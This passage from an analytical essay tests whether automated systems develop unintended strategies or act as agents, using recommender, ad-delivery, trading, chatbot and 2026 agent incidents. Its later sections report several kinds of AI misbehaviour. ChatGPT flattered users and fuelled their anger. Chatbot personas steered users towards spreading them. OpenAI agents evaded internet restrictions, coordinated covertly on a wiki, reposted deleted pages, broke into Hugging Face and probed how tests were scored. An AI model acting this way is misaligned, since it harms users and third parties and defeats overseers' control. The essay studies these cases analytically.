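Once managers receive a report about a harmful effect, they can foresee it, even if they still do not want it. It seems reasonable to call the effect tolerated once the operator knows about it, has a workable way to reduce it and leaves the system unchanged.

The extra weight for angry reactions fits this description. Facebook may not have foreseen the consequences in 2017, but it had good evidence of them by 2019 and kept some of the weight until September 2020. The reshare case is less clear, because Zuckerberg may have doubted that a remedy for civic content would work elsewhere. In a large company, a data scientist may also understand a problem long before anyone with the authority to fix it does, and the company can delay learning about it by not asking for the research.

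An effect that was tolerated may still have been unintended at first, so the Facebook case supports the outcome claim. It is poor evidence that software has escaped human direction, because Facebook's staff wrote the formula as a fixed rule, and people could change its weights and chose when to do so. The more strategic behaviour came from the publishers and parties that adapted to the formula.

### What companies disclose about their recommenders

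The theory makes its strongest predictions about recommenders that plan ahead, but companies disclose little about how many of their recommenders do. The systems they have described publicly mostly predict immediate reactions. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replies, retweets and staying on it for at least two minutes. The code the company released combined these predictions in a weighted sum that counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long users would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

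A sum like this has no term for what the user will want next month. But platforms also compare versions of their algorithms in trials and keep those that bring users back, as Milli and colleagues note. Such trials are an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied. Companies rarely publish how long the trials run or what they measure.

There are also confirmed cases of reinforcement learning. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google, 2019) describes a system tested on live YouTube traffic. It learned from logged behaviour to choose among millions of videos, and it counted rewards that arrived in the hours after the immediate click. That is long enough to learn how to extend an evening's viewing, but too short to learn how to change someone's politics over a year. The system was one of several programs that nominated videos,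 which a separate system then ranked.

Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send people notifications. *Horizon* (Gauci et al., 2018) describes the program, which was rewarded for activity on Facebook and penalized for each notification it sent. The program was designed to value long-term effects, so if its inputs reflected a user's habits, it could in principle have earned more reward by changing those habits. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it did, because the published description does not include the learned policy or follow users' habits over time.

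To apply the theory to a current system, outsiders would need to know the reward, how far ahead the system counts it, and the length of the trials used to choose between versions. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders, but an accurate explanation can omit all of these details. The Act also lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms.

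### How advertisements reach a skewed audience

Advertising provides clearer evidence of unintended outcomes, because researchers can buy advertisements themselves. They then know exactly what the advertiser asked for.

An invented example shows two ways an employer's advertisement can reach mostly men without the employer asking for it. The employer offers 50 cents per click for everyone, and the platform expects 2 per cent of people to click, so each view is worth 1 cent. If rival advertisers' best offers are worth 0.8 cents per view for a man and 1.2 cents for a woman, perhaps because shops compete to reach women, the employer wins the auctions for men and loses those for women. The same happens if the rival offers are worth 0.8 cents for everyone but the platform expects only 1 per cent of women to click, because the employer's offer is then worth only 0.5 cents per view for a woman.

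Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker's *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019) found evidence that competing bids affect who sees an advertisement. They ran a Facebook advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries and set it to reach both sexes. It reached over 20 per cent more men than women. Women who saw it were more likely to click than men, so a lack of interest cannot explain the gap. The gap was also no larger in countries where women had a weaker position in the labour market. Lambrecht and Tucker conclude that other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach women, so spending the budget efficiently meant showing the advertisement to more men.

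In this account, the shops wanted customers and the platform sold space to the best offer. Their combined decisions led to fewer women seeing the advertisement, though nobody need have wanted that. The bidders also did not need to learn about one another, unlike the simulated bidders whose offers stayed low together.

In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested whether Facebook's predictions affect who sees an advertisement. They ran sets of advertisements with the same budget and target audience but different content. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The audience was 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75 per cent Black for jobs at taxi companies. Because the advertisements faced much the same competition,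 differences in other advertisers' bids could not easily explain such large gaps.

In one experiment, the researchers made their images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. The audiences were skewed much as they had been with visible images. Facebook's system must therefore have been using the content of the images to predict who would respond, rather than following differences in how early viewers clicked.

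*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) looked for gender skew that differences in qualifications could not justify. It compared ads for jobs with similar requirements but different existing workforces. Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers were mostly men, while Instacart had a larger share of women. Facebook showed the Instacart ad to a larger share of women than the Domino's ad. The study found no such difference on LinkedIn, so the skew was not inevitable in online advertising.

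The employers did not intend these outcomes. Once the studies appeared, the platform knew that its predictions could exclude people whom employers wanted to reach. The prediction is again a fixed rule, so this evidence supports only the outcome claim.

### The remedy at Meta

In June 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case accusing it of discrimination in housing advertisements. It agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which it introduced for housing in January 2023 and later extended to jobs and credit. While an advertisement runs, the system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen it with those of the audience the advertiser chose, and adjusts Meta's bids to narrow the difference. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference by sex to 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of housing advertisements, and the difference by race to the same limit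 for 81 per cent.

Meta's engineers trained the system by reinforcement learning and rewarded it for reducing the gap. The company thus responded to an effect of one automated system's objective by adding a second system with a different objective. The settlement covered the United States, and complaints continued in Europe. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose judgments are not binding, found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users.

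*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the American remedy by buying real advertisements. The system made audiences more balanced but reached fewer people for the same budget. The settlement permits this because it measures differences between groups and sets no minimum for how many people see an advertisement. It also counts views rather than people, so showing the same advertisement repeatedly to a few women can improve the figures without informing any more women about a home. An alternative method, also tested in the study, narrowed the gap while reaching more people in every group for the same budget.

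## Incident reports, from runaway prices to AI agents on public websites

A single incident can prove that something is possible, but it seldom shows how common it is, because people report failures and nobody counts the runs without one. Five known failures would be alarming in a thousand runs of the same kind of software, and much less so in ten million. The cause can also remain in doubt for years. Incidents do have an advantage over price records, because a costly failure sometimes leads a regulator or the company itself to examine the code and logs.

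### Two booksellers and a price of 23 million dollars

In April 2011, a member of biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fruit fly development. Used copies on Amazon started at about $35, but the two sellers with new copies were asking $1.7 million and $2.2 million. Eisen described what followed in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

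He recorded the prices for several days and found two constant ratios. Once a day, the first seller set its price to 0.9983 times the second seller's. Some hours later, the second seller set its own price to 1.270589 times the first seller's new price. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

If the second seller starts at 100 dollars, it charges 126.84 after one round, about 1,080 after ten and about 1.35 million after 40. At one round a day, the price passes 23 million in the 52nd round, less than two months after the start. Eisen's record fits this closely. Ten rounds multiply a price by 10.8, and the second seller's price rose from 2.2 million to 23.7 million dollars in about ten days. The first seller then cut its price to 106.23 dollars, presumably because a person had noticed, and the second cut its own to 134.97, again 1.270589 times as much.

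Eisen guessed at the reasons for the two rules. The first seller probably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. The second seller had many good customer ratings and may not have owned a copy. If somebody ordered one, it could buy the first seller's copy and send it on, so its price had to cover the purchase. Each rule makes sense against a rival with a fixed price, but together they raise prices without limit whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1. If the second seller had added only 0.1 per cent, the product would have been just under 1 and both prices would have slowly fallen towards zero.

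This is a very clear example of the outcome claim. Both programs reacted to a competitor, but people had chosen the multipliers, and neither program learned anything. An outsider could also work out an unusual amount from the prices alone, but only because the rules were so simple.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent on the day fell by another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Some shares briefly traded at a cent and others at 100,000 dollars. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

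According to that account, an investment firm started a program at 2.32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The firm had set the program to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They then began to sell, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

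When fast traders pass contracts back and forth, they raise the volume without bringing in new buyers. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute and the selling program offers 900 in the next. If the fast traders then push the volume to 50,000, the program offers 4,500, even though nobody has become more willing to hold them. The fall ended after an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds and buyers returned.

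People have disputed the cause ever since. CME Group, which runs the exchange, replied that the firm had a legitimate reason to sell and that its orders made up a small part of the trading. The data company Nanex studied the firm's trades and argued that its program mostly waited for buyers to accept its offers, so the fast traders must have caused the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, and said he had contributed to the crash. His program placed large sell orders near the market price and kept moving them so that they would rarely go through, which made other traders think many people wanted to sell. The next year he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, the offence of placing orders with the intent to cancel them.

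Two later studies renewed support for the regulators' account. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash, and found the data consistent with a large, badly executed sale in an already nervous market. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, used records identifying the trader behind each order and found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days.

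If the fast programs were behaving as they did on any other afternoon, the unusual order is enough to explain the different result, without supposing that they had developed a new strategy. Sarao's program behaved the most strategically, as he intended.

### Knight Capital in 2012

Expensive failures can also happen without a feedback loop. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after about 45 minutes of unwanted trading. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm described a fault in how it updated its software.

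Knight had installed new code for sending out customers' orders, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an old trading function, and the missed server still had that function. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that stopped the function once an order was complete, so the function kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

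The SEC could rule out a secret trading plan because it had the program's code and Knight's records. These included 97 automatic emails about an error, sent before the market opened, which nobody at Knight had acted on. Someone who could see only the program buying and selling billions of dollars' worth of shares for no obvious reason might have thought it was a trader with a secret plan.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

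Reading a language model's code does little to explain its behavior, so the best evidence about the flattering version of ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's own review.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to its model GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company reported that the updated model had tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

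An invented example shows how adding a reward can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for a tenth of the total, the frank answer wins 0.68 to 0.54. If they count for four tenths, the flattering answer wins 0.66 to 0.62. Raising the weight of ratings above one third is enough to make the flattering answer win.

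OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed the problem. The standard measurements looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision. A trial based on which version users prefer is of little help in detecting flattery, because users may prefer the version that flatters them.

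The episode supports the outcome claim in a system with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI intended to reward approval but did not intend the flattery, and it acted within days of noticing, so it hardly tolerated the effect as Facebook did with the extra weight for angry reactions. However, the company said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and it did not publish a comparison with the same update without that reward. The experiments by Williams and colleagues make the explanation plausible, since their models learned to manipulate simulated users for approval. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the real model picked out susceptible people as the experimental models did.

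### Chatbot personas that users spread

That same spring, people began to post on forums that their chatbot had "awakened" as a being with a name and a personality. To find these people for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez read through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and a few other websites.

The accounts tended to begin with a user, most often of GPT-4o, reporting an awakening. The user would then introduce the persona on forums about AI sentience, usually with a long manifesto that the chatbot had written. Spirals were a recurring theme. Many users and their personas went on to start a project, such as a forum, a campaign for AI rights, or the sharing of "seeds" and "spores". A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and a spore is a longer record meant to let one particular persona continue elsewhere. Lopez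 tried a few seeds on a later model, ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

Her survey is good evidence that the pattern exists, but it doesn't reliably measure how many people are affected. She searched for accounts that fitted the pattern, had no comparison group and saw few complete conversations. She lists heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but these could also be common traits among people who post about such things on Reddit.

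Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few over the next months and a sudden rise at the start of April. The flattering update came out more than three weeks later, so it cannot have started the rise. She suspects an earlier update, from 27 March, but other explanations are possible, including that the first few posts inspired the rest.

Lopez compares the personas to parasites. In her view, the persona is the agent and lives on the language model, and the relationship is parasitic if it harms the user, for instance by reinforcing false beliefs. She adds that the personas, like biological parasites, need no intentions for this. But she also concludes that they genuinely care about "the Spiral", because they write about it so much to each other. This inference is weak because models can write about something without acting on it. In Tran and Yu's audit, several models wrote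 about price wars but never punished a price cut. Lopez herself also noticed that personas opposed to the spiral ideas seemed to be echoing their users.

Raymond Douglas accepts the comparison but thinks Lopez has misidentified the parasite. In *Persona Parasitology*, he argues that the pattern of text and ideas is what replicates, passing through both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. On this view, a persona that sincerely wished its user well could still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting users, since the pattern's success does not depend on the persona's intentions.

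Suppose 200 people try each posted seed and 1 per cent of them then post their own. Each seed leads to two more, and the number of new seeds doubles every round. If only 0.4 per cent post their own, each seed leads to 0.8 new ones and the practice dies out. As with the booksellers' prices, growth depends only on whether the product of two numbers is above 1, in this case the number of people who try each seed and the share who post their own. A sentence asking readers to pass the text on could raise that share enough for the practice to spread, whether a chatbot or a person wrote it and whatever the intent.

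Douglas also derived predictions that could prove him wrong. Texts that need a lasting relationship with a user should become less harmful, because a user who ends up in hospital stops posting, while texts that spread by entering the training data of future models could do more harm and still spread. Different routes should produce distinct strains, and if companies try to suppress the personas, subtler ones should replace them within months. He set late 2026 as the time to check, and said that if the phenomenon still seemed uniform by then, this would be evidence against strong selection. He also said the comparison with parasites may fail because texts can mix far more freely than genes, companies replace models every few months, and a language model, unlike a parasite, may be able to reason about what works.

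The most obvious objection is that users do the spreading. A person copies the seed, opens the forum account and presses the button, much as people used to copy out chain letters, which nobody considered agents. Lopez would reply that many of these users had shown no interest in such projects before and that the chatbot often suggested them. If so, the model influenced its user, which is more than a chain letter does. But her evidence is mostly finished posts, which rarely show whether the user or the chatbot had the idea.

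A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* distinguished three things a model trained for engagement might learn. It could easily learn to produce vaguely spiritual text once a conversation leans that way, and with somewhat more difficulty it could learn to steer susceptible users towards it. Learning to make users more susceptible over months would require a reward that spans many conversations, and the commenter doubted that GPT-4o could have managed this. The first two behaviours would be enough to explain most of what Lopez saw. The survey therefore supports the outcome claim, since OpenAI presumably wanted none of this, but it leaves the strategy claim open.

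### Agents on a German wiki

In every case so far, a person or a narrow program carried out the last step. In 2026, language-model agents began appearing on other people's websites on their own.

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language site about programming that anyone can edit, but people had edited it only about 20 times in the past decade. In September 2026 a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale Collective, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which documents about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on this wiki. The agents used more than 3,700 names over about six weeks and made about 13,000 of the edits within seven days in June.

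The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents a timed task, usually five questions to answer by searching the web. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to ask one another for answers, pool results and exchange advice on getting round their restrictions. Many of them had the same questions, so an answer found by one agent was very useful to others. The researchers could not tell whether the task was a test or part of training. This matters because training would have rewarded agents that copied good answers, which would have strengthened the habit.

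The evidence linking the activity to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. Many agents used names that referred to the company, nearly all the edits came from a cloud service it relies on heavily, and the activity stopped soon after visitors from OpenAI's own network addresses appeared. OpenAI then confirmed the link in a statement, which Engadget printed in full in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company wrote that its agents had written to several internet sites, and that it had regarded this as misalignment (a system's failure to follow what people intended) similar to cases it had already disclosed. As Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI did not say in the statement when it had learned of the episode.

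Nolan reports that when the wiki's moderators began to delete the pages, an agent put up a backup for the others to find. This bears directly on the strategy claim, because the agent responded to another party's move in a way that made deleting pages less worthwhile. But it is a single act in a very large record, and the researchers had only the posts, without the reasoning that OpenAI's systems store for each agent.

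### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected an intrusion that had gone on for days and reported it to the FBI. The intruders turned out to be agents that OpenAI had been testing on cybersecurity tasks. According to *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages in a week on their own message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

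OpenAI confirmed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised parts of both its own research systems and Hugging Face's. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had set. The Nightingale researchers believe the agents on the wiki were a separate group. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the wiki agents had permission to use the web, whereas the ones that attacked Hugging Face did not.

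Outsiders know more about this case than about most, but they disagree about the agents' motive. Tuquero writes that the agents had concluded Hugging Face would have the solution to their test. Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the terms. David Krueger, whose work on hidden incentives underlies much of the theory, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access and that a proper inquiry would need dozens of independent people.

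On either account of the motive, OpenAI supplied the aim of doing well in the test but not the means, which is the pattern the hypothesis describes. Stuart Russell told Tuquero that the agent was in essence no different from a chess program that beats him, "just a program pursuing its objectives". Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed to the training, which makes some agents very persistent, and to developers sometimes giving them impossible tasks. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, similarly told Reuters that it was important not to blame the AI, because it was only doing what it was created to do.

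These explanations make the behaviour less mysterious, but it was still unintended. They are also compatible with the strategy claim, which does not involve consciousness or malice. It is harder to say whether hundreds of agents that share methods and adapt to obstacles also meet the criteria for an autonomous agent, because that depends on tests that nobody ran during the incidents.

### How many such incidents there have been

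Both episodes came from one company's tests in the same few months, so they are weak evidence about agents in ordinary use. Reports from elsewhere are scattered. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Tuquero reports that in August a man's AI assistant booked him into gym classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list.

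The list of sites known to be affected has also grown. Volunteers told Axios that they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a school chemistry class (*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*). Most of these finds were a handful of posts, and nobody has linked most of them to a particular company. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had made unapproved edits to its wikis and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool (Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026). Heavy automated traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

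Counting incidents from public databases is risky. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. Two of its entries cover the DseWiki episode. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. Anyone who relied on the monitor would count two incidents, one in 2023 and one in 2024, when there was only one, in 2026.

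Companies' own disclosures err in the other direction. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the safety of its testing. The Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, citing NBC News, covered the suit in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times and had made 27 of these cases public. These are allegations, and even if the total were confirmed, calculating a rate would require the number of tests OpenAI ran. The company denies that it systematically neglected safety. According to Inc. Russia, it replied that all large AI developers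 face such risks and that the suit singles out one of them.

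## Tests that separate an unintended strategy from an autonomous agent

A program that is only a table of 225 prices can learn to punish a rival's price cuts. To support the agent claim, an investigator must show that a system pursues an aim across changing circumstances and beyond its operator's instructions. Researchers have proposed several tests for parts of this, but they disagree about what an agent is, so the same pricing program can pass one test and fail another.

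### When a goal is the best description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between explaining a system through physics (the physical stance) and explaining it through beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). In his view, treating a system as an agent is justified if doing so helps predict its behavior. Treating a falling stone as an agent does not help, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "keep the room near the set temperature" is about as simple and accurate as "start heating when the room is too cold".

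Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. A device description lists what the system does in response to each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action towards it. Starting from even odds, they apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, and D is its probability under the device descriptions. Suppose each of a program's daily prices has a probability of 0.9 under the agent descriptions and 0.8 under the device descriptions. After 20 days, A is about 10.5 times D, and the probability that the program is an agent is about 0.91.

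The method depends heavily on which behaviour the observer sees. Once one of Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers has settled on a price of 1.78, the device description "charge 1.78" predicts every ordinary day perfectly, and no goal-based description can predict better. After a forced price cut, the device description fails, and the observer may need the seller's whole table of 225 choices among 15 prices, which takes about 880 bits. "Maximise profit" is far shorter, provided the observer already knows how the market works, and in one version of the method every extra bit in a description halves its starting weight.

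A system can count as an agent under this method without planning or learning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. It only reacts to the board, but describing it as trying to win is much easier than listing its weights. They call the method's result a subjective probability because it depends on which goals and devices the observer has considered.

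MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. In their simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction from the goal "get the cheese" is also 80 per cent, and the score is

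0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because that is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

The score is lower for goals that are easy to reach. This helps when judging pricing programs, because den Boer and colleagues found that even random prices earned well above the competitive profit in the 2020 simulation, so high profits there are weak evidence that a program was aiming for them.

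Investigators cannot calculate this measure from records alone because they have to try other policies in the same environment, so they cannot use it for the German petrol stations. The score also depends on which outcomes they choose. Any policy without randomness looks perfectly goal-directed if the supposed goal is to take exactly the actions it takes. A recommender that steers an opinion investigators did not measure could get a low score, so a low score does not prove that a system has no goal.

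### When a program has its own agenda

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) proposed a definition meant to separate agents from ordinary software. By their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be restarted. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat does qualify.

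A program can meet the "its own agenda" condition with goals that a designer gave it, so the two booksellers' repricing programs qualify. Each read the other's price and posted a new one, which changed what it would read the next day. Franklin and Graesser concede that their class of agents is too large to be useful without further conditions. The agent claim also requires that the agenda go beyond what the operator supplied.

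### When a system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse on ice, with cheese on its right 90 per cent of the time and on its left otherwise. Whichever side the mouse chooses, it has a 75 per cent chance of ending up there and otherwise slips to the other side. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10 per cent of the time, the same choice succeeds with probability 0.30. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change will choose left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly will not adjust if the pipe gets wider.

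A further experiment can distinguish a system's goals from the means it uses to reach them. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would have no reason to adapt to the ice. Similarly, an experimenter could give a recommender simulated users whose opinions have no effect on their clicks. If the recommender still adapted to the way its choices changed opinions, changing opinions would be a goal in itself.

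The criterion gives three different results for pricing software. Suppose customers start to treat a high price as a sign of quality, so raising it increases sales.

- A fixed repricing rule fails. The second bookseller's program would go on multiplying its rival's price by the same number.
- A Q-learning program passes while it is learning. Its estimates for high prices rise and its policy changes, though slowly if it rarely experiments.
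- The same program, frozen after training, fails on its own because it keeps using the old table. It passes if training counts as part of the system, because training in the changed market would have produced a different table.

Freezing the program does not change its table or the price it charges that day. The investigator therefore has to choose the system's boundary and the period over which to apply the criterion. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

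But the boundary can extend beyond training to include the people who design and revise the system. A thermostat passes the test if its designers are included, because they would have built it differently for a different heater. A fixed repricing rule passes if the bookseller who would revise it is included. With a wide enough boundary, almost any useful program is part of an agent, but that agent is the firm, and nobody doubts that firms have aims. The claim that the program itself is an agent requires it to pass without the firm's staff, which leads back to the dispute over who the optimiser is.

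Passing the criterion is also different from having a contingent strategy. The frozen table punishes price cuts but does not adapt. A program that learns to bid 0.95 in a second-price auction adapts throughout training but ends with a fixed bid. The strategy claim and the agency claim therefore need separate evidence.

Applying the criterion can correct mistakes about incentives. Tom Everitt, one of the co-authors, had earlier proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past users' clicks, it already reflects how recommendations changed those users. Had those users responded differently, the model would be different, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender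 may therefore still be influencing people in a goal-directed way, which the original diagram did not show.

### Testing language models for goals

A language model's weights stay fixed during use, but the model can read earlier results and change its plan. Depending on the definition, this is either a new policy or one large policy responding to new input. Either way, an investigator can change what the model's actions achieve and see whether its behaviour changes in response. Tran and Yu did something close to this in a trading experiment, where Qwen3-8B barely changed its orders when more random trading made large orders less costly.

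Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate a lack of ability from a failure to use it. Their score compares a model's result with the result it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, the model must measure blocks with an unreliable ruler and stack the two tallest. Suppose two random blocks reach 15 centimetres on average, the model reaches 17, and its skill at measuring single blocks implies it could have reached 18. It then scores two-thirds. Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current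 ones.

The score covers only the goal given to the model, so a perfectly obedient tool would score 1. The score could still help explain unwanted behaviour. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles require people to pursue goals only partially. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. A model that uses all its capabilities to finish a test may also use means its operator prohibited.

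Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout. But when they put a useless key in a maze without a door, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The model may only have learned that keys usually matter, though an observer might conclude that it wanted them. Tran and Yu's trained sellers, which copied an irrelevant reference price, showed a similar weakness.

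The researchers also trained separate programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze and plans several moves long, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with both. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify a model's goal, because a model may fail through lack of ability or behave well only while doing so serves another goal. Their evidence comes from one model that could see the whole maze. A probe for an unknown aim on the open internet would be much harder to build, because nobody would know what to look for.

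In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such test can be objective. They ask whether a mouse that heads for cheese wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A pricing program's aim could likewise be profit, profit without price wars, or more profit than its rival, and its behaviour may fit all three. Looking inside the model does not remove the ambiguity, since someone still has to decide which goal an internal state represents.

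They think the problem is worse when several agents interact. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Modelling what each believes about the other soon takes too much computation to be practical. The same problem arises when two sellers both charge high prices, because each may be deterring the other or may have failed to learn.

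The objection is strong against a single score meant to measure how much of an agent a system is. It is weaker against narrower predictions, such as whether a program will match a forced price cut or continue after its task has ended, because experiments can prove them wrong.

### Five questions for each case

The disagreements over agency matter less if an investigator replaces the word with narrower questions:

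1. Was the policy written or learned?
2. Does it react to what others do?
3. Would it change if its effects changed?
4. Does the aim carry over to new settings or outlast the task?
5. Does the operator's objective already explain the behaviour?

The first two questions bear mainly on the strategy claim, and the others on the agent claim. An operator's objective can explain a strategy that the operator never intended, as when a program designed to maximise profit learns to punish price cuts. So a "yes" to the last question counts against an independent aim, but not against an unintended strategy.

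| Case | Written or learned? | Reacts to others? | Changes if its effects change? | Aim carries over or outlasts the task? | Operator's objective explains it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book price loop | Written | Yes, by a fixed multiple | No, until a person steps in | No | Yes, each rule suited its seller |
| Simulated price-setters (Calvano and colleagues) | Learned | Yes, they punish price cuts | Yes while learning, no once frozen | Poorly at first against unfamiliar rivals | Yes, profit |
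| German petrol stations | Unknown | Yes, they follow price cuts | Unknown | Unknown | Probably, profit |
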